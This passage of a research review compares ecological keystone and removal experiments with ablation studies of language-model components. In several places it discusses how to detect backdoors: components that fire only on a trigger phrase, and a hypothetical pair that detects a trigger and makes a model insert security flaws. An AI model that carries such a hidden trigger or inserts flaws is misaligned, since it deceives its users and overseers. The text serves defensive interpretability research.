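- Random removal had to reach about 144,000 neurons, roughly a tenth of the network, before all four scores hit zero.
- Fixing the 90 neurons at their average activation caused the same collapse as zeroing them, so the model needs their changing values and not just a large constant.

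These neurons would seem to be dominant by rank, since the researchers chose them for high activation, but they are not dominant by Power and colleagues' formula, which uses share instead of rank. When removing a group destroys everything, its community importance falls to 1 only if the group is as abundant as all the rest together. For 90 neurons out of 1.2 million, each would have to be nearly 14,000 times as active as the average neuron. If they were 100 times as active, their community importance would be about 140.

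So the formula probably still classes these 90 parts as keystones, but mostly because any 90 parts of such a large network have a tiny share. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker made the same complaint about top predators. "Dominant" is the more useful description for anyone looking for rarely active parts. Ji and colleagues searched only among the most active neurons, so their result doesn't show how much the less active ones matter.

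### Critical neurons in 21 models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, chose neurons by sensitivity instead. They added strong random noise to a model's input 100 times, ranked its neurons by how far their activations moved, and masked them from the top of the ranking until perplexity had risen tenfold. In 21 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, this took between three and 45 neurons. Masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to about 22,000, and masking three in Gemma-7B raised it from 10 to more than 10²¹.

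They also tested activity as a predictor by masking up to 1,000 neurons in order of activation size in three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters. Perplexity rose only modestly. The two teams measured different outcomes, which may explain why this seems to contradict the result on keystone neurons. In Qwen3-8B, masking the keystone neurons reduced scores on all four benchmarks to zero, while perplexity on web text rose only from 15.74 to 19.53. A test based on perplexity could easily have missed them.

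The sensitivity score does not show how active the critical neurons are, because noise could strongly move a neuron that is always active or one that is usually quiet. But they must be active somewhere in ordinary text, because masking a neuron that is already at zero changes nothing. In one model, Qin and colleagues found the same three critical neurons using different kinds of text in five languages, which suggests that these neurons are active in nearly every text. Most of the critical neurons are in the same part of the feed-forward layers that produces the super experts' extreme outputs. Like the super experts, they may act mainly on one early token, but this is a guess.

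Each of these neurons looks unimportant when masked alone. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four of them. Masking any one raised the model's perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and masking any three raised it to at most 24.9. Masking all four raised it to 1.6 million.

The effect of removing a single neuron may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons, the median effect of removing one was about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone can produce. For most neurons in such a model, we therefore can't test whether activity predicts individual impact.

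The teams count different things as neurons. Ji and colleagues treat each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron and find 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B. Qin and colleagues' proportions imply about 226 million in Llama-3-8B, a model of the same size. Any share based on counting neurons could therefore differ by a factor of about 180 between the two papers.

### Selective neurons and rare features

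*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments at DeepMind in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured how well the networks still classified images. They found little relationship between how selective a neuron was and how much deleting it harmed classification, although earlier research had paid much attention to selective neurons such as "cat neurons", which respond only to pictures of cats. They also found that deleting neurons did more damage to networks that had memorised their training images than to networks that had learned to classify new ones.

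A selective neuron can still be active often, as a cat neuron would be in a collection made up mostly of cats. The 2018 study also measured overall accuracy, which can hide a large effect on a single class. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a neuron essential to one class and irrelevant to the rest could lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The 2018 finding is therefore a reason not to assume that a neuron with an obvious meaning is important, but it does not rule out large effects on particular inputs.

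Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of rarely active features on particular inputs. They took learned features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on no more than 1 per cent of tokens, and grouped those whose activity rose and fell together from one layer to the next. When asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. When the group of features for China was set to zero, the model's first choice became "Madrid", at 39 per cent, which is still a capital but of the wrong country.

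Removing one of these groups often left the model's performance on other tasks intact, so its removal would barely change average performance on general text. But rarity did not guarantee importance either, since only two or three of the rare groups had a marked effect for a typical prompt.

### Which measures of activity fail

Frequency of use fails most clearly as a measure of importance. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it correctly predicts the importance of most experts on the comment-labelling task, but not of the few whose removal makes the model fail. Peak output size identifies those few, but in gpt-oss it picks out two experts whose removal barely affects the same task. Average activation identifies neurons whose removal ruins benchmark scores, but misses smaller sets whose removal raises perplexity by a factor of thousands or more. Each failure is specific to particular models, units and outcomes,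 so none of these measures is useless everywhere.

Engineers have responded by scoring experts on what they contribute when the router picks them. One widely used score, REAP, multiplies the size of an expert's output by the weight the router gives it, then averages over only the tokens on which the expert is active. This resembles an ecologist's effect per individual. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) notes that REAP helps to keep rarely used experts that contribute a lot when active, and *KEEP* (2026) reports that REAP prunes better than scores based on frequency or on the router alone. REAP still measures output, not impact, and the gpt-oss result shows that the two can differ.

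None of these results concern behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Super experts, keystone neurons and critical neurons all support general ability, and almost any text brings them into use. The rare features are closer to trigger-only behaviour, but an ordinary question about China can activate them. A component that responded only to a secret phrase would have a frequency, peak and average of zero on ordinary text, and REAP would have no active tokens to average over.

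## What do brief and sustained disturbances each reveal?

Recordings of activity can miss critical components, so researchers have to disturb a network to find them. Ecologists learned that the length of a disturbance affects what it reveals. *Perturbation Experiments in Community Ecology* (Bender, Case and Gilpin, 1984) divided field experiments into two kinds. In a pulse experiment, ecologists change a population once, for example by adding 50 snails, and watch the community respond. In a press experiment, they maintain the change until the other species settle at new levels. Paine's work at Mukkaw Bay was a press experiment, because he kept removing starfish for five years.

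Bender and colleagues showed that the first response to a pulse gives the direct effect of one species on another, without the influence of a third species. The settled response to a press gives the net effect, which combines all direct and indirect effects. The two can have opposite signs, so an ecologist who confuses them may conclude that a predator harms a species that in fact benefits from it.

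### Direct and net effects

Both results follow from the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of interacting populations. For species i,

dN_i/dt = N_i (r_i + α_i1 N_1 + α_i2 N_2 + …)

Here N_i is the abundance of species i and r_i is its growth rate per individual in an empty habitat. Each individual of species j changes that rate by α_ij. When every population is steady, the bracket is zero for every species. If an ecologist then adds a few individuals of species j, population i starts to change, and its rate of change per added individual is

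J_ij = α_ij N_i

These values form the interaction matrix, J. Each row belongs to the species affected and each column to the species that causes the effect.

An entry in J depends on how common the affected species is. If each starfish lowers the growth rate per mussel by 0.001 a day, the entry is −1 for a bed of 1,000 mussels and −0.1 for a bed of 100. Terry, Tabi and colleagues warn in *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity* that ecologists use overlapping names for J and the table of α values, although the two measure different things.

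Let x stand for how far each population is from its steady level, and u for any constant input from outside, such as a fixed number of predators added each week. For small disturbances,

dx/dt = J x + u

In a pulse experiment, u is zero and only species j starts away from its steady level. Species i therefore begins to change at a rate of J_ij times the size of the pulse, and an ecologist who measures that early change can work out J_ij. In a press experiment, u stays constant until the populations stop changing. At that point dx/dt is zero, which gives

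x = −J⁻¹ u

The entries of −J⁻¹ are the net effects only if the community is stable and the press is small (Giordano and Altafini, 2017, *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*).

### A predator that helps its prey

An invented community shows how the two measurements can disagree. A predator eats both a mussel and a weaker competitor, and the mussel crowds the competitor off the rock. The matrix J is:

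| | Caused by weak competitor | Caused by mussel | Caused by predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on weak competitor | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Effect on mussel | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Effect on predator | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The predator's direct effect on the weak competitor is −0.2. But when an ecologist adds predators at a constant rate of one unit, the community settles with the predator up by 1.06, the mussel down by 1.06 and the weak competitor up by 0.64. The competitor's change has two parts:

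(−0.2 × 1.06) + (−0.8 × −1.06) = −0.21 + 0.85 = +0.64

The predator still reduces the competitor by 0.21 by eating it. However, the predator eats far more mussels, and the space they leave increases the competitor by 0.85.

A pulse experiment on the same community would give the right direct effect only if the ecologist measured early. Suppose the ecologist adds one unit of predators once, then divides the competitor's change by the time elapsed. After 0.1 time units the estimate is −0.15, a quarter too weak. After 0.5 it is almost zero, and after 1 it is +0.08, because the loss of mussels has begun to help the competitor. Adding up the competitor's deviations over the whole recovery gives 0.64, which equals the press result because, in this linear model, a press is equivalent to a new pulse at every moment.

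Aguilar, Suweis and colleagues found such sign changes in models fitted to real data (*Unraveling the temporal dependence of ecological interaction measures*, 2025). In one model, yeast grows on the sugar galactose and produces ethanol, which it can also consume. Adding ethanol at the start initially speeds up the yeast's growth. But the larger population uses up the galactose sooner and then has to switch to ethanol, on which it grows more slowly. An experimenter who measured growth at that stage would conclude that ethanol harms yeast.

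The same team reanalysed an experiment on three grasshopper species in grassland enclosures. The original researchers had reported the interactions only for day 28 and explained them by overlapping diets and possible benefits to plants from enriched soil. Aguilar and colleagues found that many of the interactions changed sign during the experiment. Some of these changes may be noise, but a biological explanation based on one date is weak if another date would have required the opposite explanation.

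The result of a press also depends on what the ecologist keeps constant. In the invented community, adding predators at a constant rate raises the competitor's population by 0.64, while holding the predator population one unit above normal raises the competitor's by 0.60. Novak, Yeakel and colleagues (2016) show in *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* that presses on growth rates and presses on abundances require different matrices, which are related by a simple rescaling.

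The linear theory can fail when a disturbance is large. In *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Pulses*, Holt (2008) models a population with separate generations that receives extra food once. For one choice of values, quadrupling the normal food supply quadruples the population in the next generation. By then the food has returned to normal, and overcrowding cuts the following generation to a fifth of its usual size. A researcher who measured only the first of these generations would see only the benefit of extra food. Removing a species completely, or setting a component's output to zero, is also a large disturbance.

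### Predicting the outcome of a press

Reversals like the one in the invented community may be common. In *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009) calculated −J⁻¹ for nine food webs, from an estuary, a stream and seven soils. In 40 per cent of the links between a predator and its prey, a sustained increase in the predator would raise the prey's numbers. In seven of the nine webs, species with few feeding links had larger net effects than species with many, perhaps because opposing effects cancel out when a species has many links. This is some reason to search among inconspicuous parts of neural networks, although having few links isn't the same as being rare.

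Montoya and colleagues calculated these effects by estimating the entries of J from feeding rates and body sizes, without pressing any real community. For the estuary, they assumed that every predator converts food into biomass with 10 per cent efficiency. *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments* (Yodzis, 1988) suggests that such calculations are risky. Yodzis built plausible matrices for real food webs and simulated presses on them. When he knew direct effects only to within an order of magnitude, the outcomes were so indeterminate that he often could not say whether a species would increase or decline.

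In the invented community, for example, the predator helps the weak competitor only if the mussel's effect on that competitor is more negative than −0.2. An ecologist who estimated the mussel's effect at −0.8 when the true value was −0.15 would predict the wrong sign for the predator's effect, even though the estimate was within an order of magnitude.

Koslicki and Novak (2017), in *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks*, give a more realistic case with four species: a basal species, a consumer that eats it, and two predators that eat the consumer, one of which also eats the other. When they reduce the benefit the top predator gets from the consumer from 0.045 to 0.005, a sustained boost to the middle predator raises the top predator's numbers instead of lowering them. Another net effect also changes sign. But when the four species form a chain in which each eats only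 the one below, no error in the interaction strengths can change the sign of any net effect.

Ecologists therefore went on to study when prediction fails. Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, found that uncertainty makes predictions unreliable in webs with as few as about 25 pairwise interactions, unless ecologists know the interaction strengths precisely. Rough estimates of strength still predicted outcomes better on average than the signs of the interactions alone. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* adds that ecologists need not measure every interaction equally well, and develops a method for choosing which ones to measure carefully.

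Some communities are more predictable than others. Giordano and Altafini prove that if a community is stable and all its interactions are beneficial, as between plants and their pollinators, a sustained increase in one species cannot lower any other. Kawatsu (2024), in *Unraveling emergent network indeterminacy in complex ecosystems*, finds that indeterminacy is unlikely in large communities of competitors or of species that help each other, but common in food webs that predators control from the top. Iles and Novak, in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically-Constrained Food Webs*, use webs in which body size constrains who eats whom to dispute the general assumption that complexity makes prediction harder. Yodzis's warning still applies to many food webs, but not to all complex systems.

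### One pass through a network

The same algebra applies to neural networks, but it is simpler because no effect can return to the component that caused it within a single forward pass. In a forward pass, a language model processes its input once to predict the next token, and each component uses only what earlier layers have produced. This includes any information an attention head takes from earlier tokens.

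Let B_ij be the direct effect of component j on component i, meaning the change in i's output when a researcher changes j's output by one unit and holds everything between them fixed. B² then contains the effects that pass through one intermediate component, B³ those that pass through two, and so on. With n components, no path has more than n − 1 steps, so the sum ends:

net effects = I + B + B² + … + B^(n−1) = (I − B)⁻¹

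The identity matrix, I, represents each component's change to itself. If J = B − I, the ecologists' −J⁻¹ equals (I − B)⁻¹. In the food web, unlike in a feedforward network, an effect can pass from predator to mussel and back, so the number of paths has no limit. Applying the ecologists' theory to neural networks in this way is an inference, but the algebra is exact for a linear system.

A direct effect can reverse here too. Suppose component A has a direct effect of +0.5 on the score of some answer. It also has an effect of +1 on a later component, B1, which has an effect of −0.8 on the score. The net effect is

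0.5 + (1 × −0.8) = −0.3

A would seem to support the answer if a researcher looked only at what A adds to the score. But ablating A would raise the score, because B1 would no longer push the score down as strongly.

In a model with 48 layers, counting each layer as a single component, an effect can travel from the first layer to the last along 2⁴⁶ paths, or about 70 trillion. Researchers can't examine these one by one, but they can ablate a component and run the model to measure the net effect across all paths for that input. They can also measure a direct effect by holding the intermediate components at their original values, which no ecologist can do. Yodzis, by contrast, had to predict net effects from uncertain direct ones.

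They cannot assume, however, that one matrix B describes the network on all inputs, because components respond nonlinearly and B changes with the text. A neuron that stays at zero on ordinary text, even when its input changes slightly, has no effect on anything in a matrix measured on that text, but it could have large effects in one measured on text that contains a trigger.

A single pass also can't separate the effects of a brief disturbance (a pulse) from those of a sustained one (a press), because no process continues afterwards that could settle. The distinction applies only when the network's later state depends on its earlier state.

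### A pulse to a recurrent network

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every step, so its later state depends on its earlier one. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to remember two bits. The network had four stable patterns of activity, one for each combination of bits, and brief input signals switched it between them.

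The researchers then added 100 redundant neurons. Their activity reflected the stored bits just as the original neurons' activity did, but they had no structured connections through which to influence the memory. The researchers also added strong random connections within and between the two groups, so the redundant neurons did affect the activity of the original, "coding" neurons. Neither activity nor a map of the connections would have made it obvious which group mattered for the memory.

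Both the coding neurons and the redundant neurons directly affected other neurons, but Dinc and colleagues found that only perturbing the coding neurons had a lasting effect on the memory. When they perturbed the redundant neurons, the memory did not change, and the network quickly returned to its original state after they stopped.

The researchers built the redundant neurons to be ineffective, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a discovery. They also report that networks trained on a similar task contained few or no such neurons. The experiment still suggests a use for pulses beyond measuring direct effects. A brief disturbance can push a system with several stable states into a new one, where it stays. Similarly, the mussels at Mukkaw Bay stayed after the removals ended.

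### One token or every token

When a language model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input for later ones, as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens) (2026)* explains. This feedback makes an intervention at one token similar to a pulse if the model keeps writing, and an intervention at every token of the answer similar to a press. If the researcher looks only at the next token, there is no feedback, and the pulse shows only an effect within one pass.

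Most experiments that compare brief and sustained disturbances use steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to the running sum of layer outputs to encourage or suppress a behaviour. These experiments show whether the effect of a brief intervention lasts, but they can't identify a keystone because steering doesn't remove a component.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering a model throughout its answer with steering that starts at the last token of the prompt and soon stops. Across four models and five tasks, a short intervention, sometimes at only one token, often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It even affected the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning, well after the steering had ended.

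But these interventions last longer than they seem to. A model stores information about each token it processes, and attention heads keep reading that information for the rest of the answer. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment (2026)* distinguishes steering at every position from steering only on the prompt, and notes that altered prompt states can still affect the text after direct intervention stops. Steering one token is therefore more like introducing a long-lived animal than adding food that is soon gone.

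A proof by Zhu and Zhu supports this reading. An attention head takes a weighted average of information stored at earlier tokens. The proof shows that, under certain conditions, altering one stored token can have exactly the same effect on a head's output as adding a token to the prompt. Suppose the original token has a weight of 1 and the added token would have a weight of 3. The altered token then needs a weight of 4, with one quarter of its information coming from the original token and three quarters from the added one. The proof covers the attention output at a single layer, with the rest of the context held fixed, and the match becomes less accurate as the attending token's state changes. Still, it shows how one change could affect the whole answer, as an extra instruction in the prompt would.

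To create a true pulse, a researcher could intervene at one token, let the model write a few words, and then recompute all the stored states from the text alone. The behaviour would continue if the words were sustaining it and stop if it had depended on the altered states.

Intermittent steering also suggests that the effects of separate interventions don't add up. If every steered token contributed equally and independently, steering half of them would produce half the effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token (2026)* reports that steering a random selection of tokens recovered most of the effect of steering every token, while harming fluency less. The tests covered reducing toxic language and encouraging emotional language in two families of models. Beyond some point, more steering seems to add little, so dividing the effect of a press by its length would understate what each intervention can do alone.

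Continuous steering can also push a model into a state that it would never normally reach. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference (2025)* reports that continuous steering can make a model repeatedly output a word such as "Since", and proposes steering that starts strongly and then fades. If ablation throughout an answer produces similar nonsense, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the component was essential to the behaviour under study. Comparisons should also separate duration from total strength, since steering 100 tokens usually involves far more intervention than steering one. *Right Token, Right Time (2026)* controls for this by fixing the direction, the strength per token and the overall budget, and varying only which tokens are steered.

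### Early effects and eventual behaviour

The first change inside a model may be a poor guide to what it eventually does. *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs (2026)* steered a model at every step and measured how much its text repeated itself, using 36 combinations of steering direction, steering strength and sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It also tracked an internal quantity it associated with repetition. The change in repetition correlated at only 0.199 with the immediate change in that quantity, but at 0.842 with its change later in the text.

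This resembles the difference between the first response to a pulse and the settled response to a press. However, the higher correlation doesn't show that the internal change caused the repetition. By the later measurement, the model's input included its own repetitive text, which could have changed the internal quantity.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, argues that some behaviours take only a brief intervention to start but a sustained one to undo. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and prompts to which it sometimes gave a true answer and sometimes a false one. Akarlar replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the state from another answer to the same prompt. Inserting a state from a false answer into a true one for a single token made the answer false in up to 87.5 per cent of trials. At layer 20, the reverse replacement corrected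 the answer in 12.5 per cent of trials when it lasted one token and 33.3 per cent when it lasted four tokens in a row.

The evidence for this asymmetry is thin. Each figure comes from 24 trials, so replacing four tokens instead of one raised the number of corrections from three to eight. In another set of trials, a one-token replacement at the same layer and step corrected 29.2 per cent, which would leave almost no advantage for the longer intervention. The control experiments all started from false answers, so they don't show how often an irrelevant replacement would have made a true answer false. When Akarlar asked the model again, it answered correctly only 10.4 per cent of the time, which suggests that errors on these prompts were easy to produce.

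The timing of ablation could still help researchers search for the components behind a backdoor. Suppose one component recognises the trigger and another helps to write the flawed code. Ablating the first only on the trigger should prevent the behaviour, while ablating it only during the answer may come too late, because the stored states already carry the signal. The results should be reversed for the second component. Ablating each component throughout would hide this difference, because both would look equally important.

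### Deletion followed by training

Even an ablation that lasts for a whole answer leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas the remaining populations in Paine's experiment changed. The closest equivalent in a network is to delete a component and then continue training, which adjusts the remaining weights in response to errors in the output. The researcher would measure the effect once performance had stopped changing.

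The result could be very different from that of an ordinary ablation. If training lets other components take over the deleted one's role, a deletion that was disastrous at first may end up having almost no net effect, even though the original network depended on that component. An ordinary ablation measures how much the existing network depends on a component, while deletion followed by training tests whether a network can learn to work without it.

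For behaviour that appears only after a trigger, the choice of training text would matter as much as the length of training. If deletion damaged both this behaviour and the model's general abilities, further training on ordinary text might restore only the general abilities, because the text never contains the trigger phrase. A researcher would have to test with the trigger to notice that the behaviour was still missing.

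## Why can removing one component give the wrong answer?

Removing a critical part of a system can do little damage, which makes the part look unimportant. This can happen because other parts take over its role, even in a network that nobody retrains, or because several parts already share the role and the system can spare any one of them. The act of removal can also do harm of its own, which usually makes an unimportant part look critical.

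### The kangaroo rats of Portal

In 1977, ecologists near Portal, Arizona, began keeping three species of kangaroo rat out of fenced plots of desert shrubland. Small holes in the fences let other rodents in. Brown and Heske reported in 1990 that, after twelve years, tall grasses were about three times as dense and rodents typical of grassland had moved in. The strong effects took more than ten years to appear, according to Power and colleagues, and ecologists know of them largely because Brown and Heske continued the experiment after their funding ended. If they had stopped after five years, they might have concluded that kangaroo rats barely affected the plants.

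Ernest and Brown (2001) report in *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization* that the other rodents failed for almost 20 years to use the food that the kangaroo rats no longer ate. Then, in 1995, a pocket mouse species new to the area colonised the site and compensated "almost completely" for the missing animals.

The replacement did not last. Diaz and Ernest (2021), in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, analysed records up to January 2020. They estimated each rodent's energy use from its body mass and defined compensation as

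compensation = (E_without − E_with) / K

Here E is the energy that the other seed-eating rodents use on plots without and with kangaroo rats, and K is the energy kangaroo rats use on the control plots.

| Period | Kangaroo rats' share of energy use on control plots | Compensation by other rodents | Total energy use without kangaroo rats, relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 92% | 18% | 30% |
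| 1997–2010 | about 70% | 58% | 71% |
| 2010–2020 | about 70% | 28% | 50% |

Removing the same animals therefore appeared to reduce the community's energy use by 70, 29 or 50 per cent, depending on the period. The pocket mouse became scarce around 2010, possibly because of drought, and no other small rodent took its place. Compensation by other species was not detectably higher in the last period than in the first. The removal reduced energy use less than in the first period mainly because kangaroo rats by then used a smaller share of the energy. A small loss can mean that other species compensated or that the removed species had been using less energy, and ecologists can tell which only by measuring how the other species responded.

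Compensation also varies between places. In a Great Plains grassland, the remaining plants eventually made up all the growth lost with the dominant species, but in a Chihuahuan Desert grassland they never did, according to *The role of dominant species in community organization and aboveground production*.

### Self-repair in language models

Ablating a component changes the input to later components, and their output can then change in a way that compensates for the loss within the same forward pass. Researchers call this self-repair.

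Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup components in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. Three attention heads supply the name "Mary". When the researchers ablated them, other heads, which they called backup name movers, supplied it instead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that other layers also compensate when a whole attention layer is missing. They were surprised to see this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training and so prepares a network for losses.

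Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the response to removing single heads. They used the logit, the score that a model gives a token before turning its scores into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

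If an attention head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3, or 60 per cent of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair on ordinary text for many heads in the late layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model overcorrected and did better without the head. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain all of these effects.

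Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the Mary and John example. In intact GPT-2 small, the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating the three main heads cut this margin by only 0.28. When the researchers also held eight known backup heads at their normal outputs, so they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The total drop was therefore 0.85, and the ordinary ablation had revealed only about a third of it.

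Backups may not switch on at all, however. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons account for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components push against that verdict in the intact model, in proportion to the core's signal. Of 81 later units that the core could influence, 52 opposed its signal and 16 reinforced it. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like a backup taking over. But when the researchers varied the signal gradually, the response followed a roughly straight line, with no threshold at which a backup switched on.

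Their evidence comes from one task and one token of the answer, so other kinds of self-repair may work differently. Under either explanation, ablation understates the importance of the component it removes. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, researchers could find many compensating components in the intact model, because these components are already working there.

### Measuring again after a removal

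An ordinary search would also miss a dormant backup. In *Keystone Predation and Interaction Strength*, Navarrete and Menge (1996) describe an experiment on the Oregon coast in which they removed starfish, predatory snails called whelks, both or neither, and recorded how many transplanted mussels survived. The starfish ate mussels heavily whether or not whelks were there. The whelks had an important effect only where the starfish were missing, so an experiment that removed only whelks would have made them look irrelevant.

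Gong and colleagues prove that the same can happen in a network. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in every measurement of them in the intact model, including the effect of ablating each one. Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice:

score = effect of ablating the candidate after the main components are gone − effect of ablating it in the intact model

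On GPT-2 small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score that used only the intact model and 50 per cent for guessing. Initially removing three different heads, chosen to cause similar damage, reduced the figure from 94 to 40 per cent. Finding the backups therefore depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model.

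The method seems to work less well outside this well-studied case. In tests on other mechanisms, the score agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 instances, but the average agreement was weak (about 0.12, where 1 is perfect). The method also requires researchers to already know the main components, and someone searching for an unknown backdoor does not know them.

Researchers can apply the same principle without knowing the main components by updating their measurements as they remove components. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes a study of a 48-head network in which researchers removed the heads with the smallest effects and remeasured the remaining heads after each removal. A head that looked dispensable at the start could turn out to be important once its partners were gone.

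### When several components share a role

Suppose components A and B both detect a trigger, and a signal from either is enough to make the model insert a security flaw.

| Components removed | Triggered prompts that produce the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A | 100% |
| B | 100% |
| A and B | 0% |

Each removal alone costs nothing, so A and B each have a community importance of zero. Removing the pair costs everything. The difference is their interaction:

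interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B = 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 percentage points

Both components are active whenever the trigger appears, so neither is a dormant backup. The error comes entirely from testing them one at a time.

Ecologists use the term diffuse predation for a similar arrangement among predators, in which several species together control their prey and no single species has most of the effect. Menge and colleagues (1994), in *Variation in Interaction Strength in a Rocky Intertidal Habitat*, found it in a sheltered cove in Oregon, where starfish, whelks and possibly other predators jointly limited the mussels. They also checked 11 features that ecologists had proposed for telling diffuse from keystone predation, and none of them distinguished the two. The Portal ecologists excluded all three kangaroo rat species together, so they can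 identify only a keystone guild, not a single keystone species.

Groups of neurons differ widely in how much their members share the work. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of all 64 combinations of six neurons from a group associated with the word "an" and vowels. The tests used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match and grows as they differ. Removing one of the strongest neurons barely changed the predictions, so single removals would have missed the group's effect. Removing a second raised the divergence to 0.65, and a third raised it to 2.20. Single removals would have worked for another group, which copies earlier text, because removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

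This error is worse when a researcher records only whether the answer changed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies the heads that favour general knowledge when it conflicts with a picture, in models that process both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5 per cent of those answers no single removal was enough. The figure was 35.3 per cent in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect. Even when the answer stayed the same, removing one head lowered the favoured answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so a researcher who recorded the margin would have noticed these heads.

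The same heads can also look independent for one outcome but not for another. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing ten heads together did 0.96 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately for one kind, but 1.27 to 1.48 times as much for the other two.

Removing several components together can address this problem, but the number of possible groups grows too fast for researchers to test them all. Six neurons can be combined in 64 ways, and 20 in more than a million. A model with 100,000 neurons has about five billion pairs. Power and colleagues note that exhaustive removal experiments are impossible in most natural communities for the same reason, so researchers need other evidence to decide which groups to test.

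Removing more components does not always do more damage. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network that classifies sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The separate effects of removing two of its heads added up to 2.24, but removing both together cut performance by only 0.73. Removing at least one of the heads alone must therefore have cut performance by 1.12 or more, and removing the other as well undid part of that damage. That single removal overstated how much the network lost without both heads.

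Removing more of the network can reverse the result. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes a small trained network whose correct behaviour was to read one input format literally and invert the meaning of the other. Deleting one head made the network invert both formats. Deleting that head and the feed-forward part of the same layer made it read both literally. If inversion were a backdoor, the smaller deletion would seem to spread it to every input and the larger one to remove it.

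### Damage from the act of removal

An ecologist who pulls up plants also disturbs the soil. *Functional diversity revealed by removal experiments* (Díaz, Symstad and colleagues, 2003) divides the measured effect of a removal into the loss of the organism, the response of the remaining organisms, and the disturbance from the removal itself. Chemicals that kill soil microbes can leave residues that change the nutrient supply, and fences can trap seeds and debris. Such disturbance tends to dominate the measured effect at first, and may fade within a few years or remain detectable for decades.

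The Portal ecologists controlled for the effect of the fences by also fencing the control plots, but with holes large enough for kangaroo rats. Another control is to remove an equal amount of something else. In a mountain meadow, Lyons and Schwartz removed either the rarest plant species or an equal weight of the most abundant ones. According to Díaz and colleagues, losing the rare species made it easier for an exotic plant to invade. The amount of plant material removed can't explain that difference. The result is also direct evidence that rare species can matter more than their weight suggests.

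Removing a component from a network also causes disturbance, because researchers have to replace its output with some value. A value the component never normally produces may disrupt later layers. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) separate this added noise from the loss of useful information. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the open model Mistral 7B and measured how often it still predicted the next token correctly.

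| Replacement value | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% |
| The neuron's most common value | 51.3% |
| Its mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Its values on random or generated text | 17.9–27.0% |

Most of the damage in the last row must come from the replacement values, since the first three methods also remove all the information the neurons carry about the current text. Other researchers usually resample from prompts similar to the one they are testing, which may do less harm. No method was best everywhere. In an image model, for example, the three constant values gave statistically indistinguishable results.

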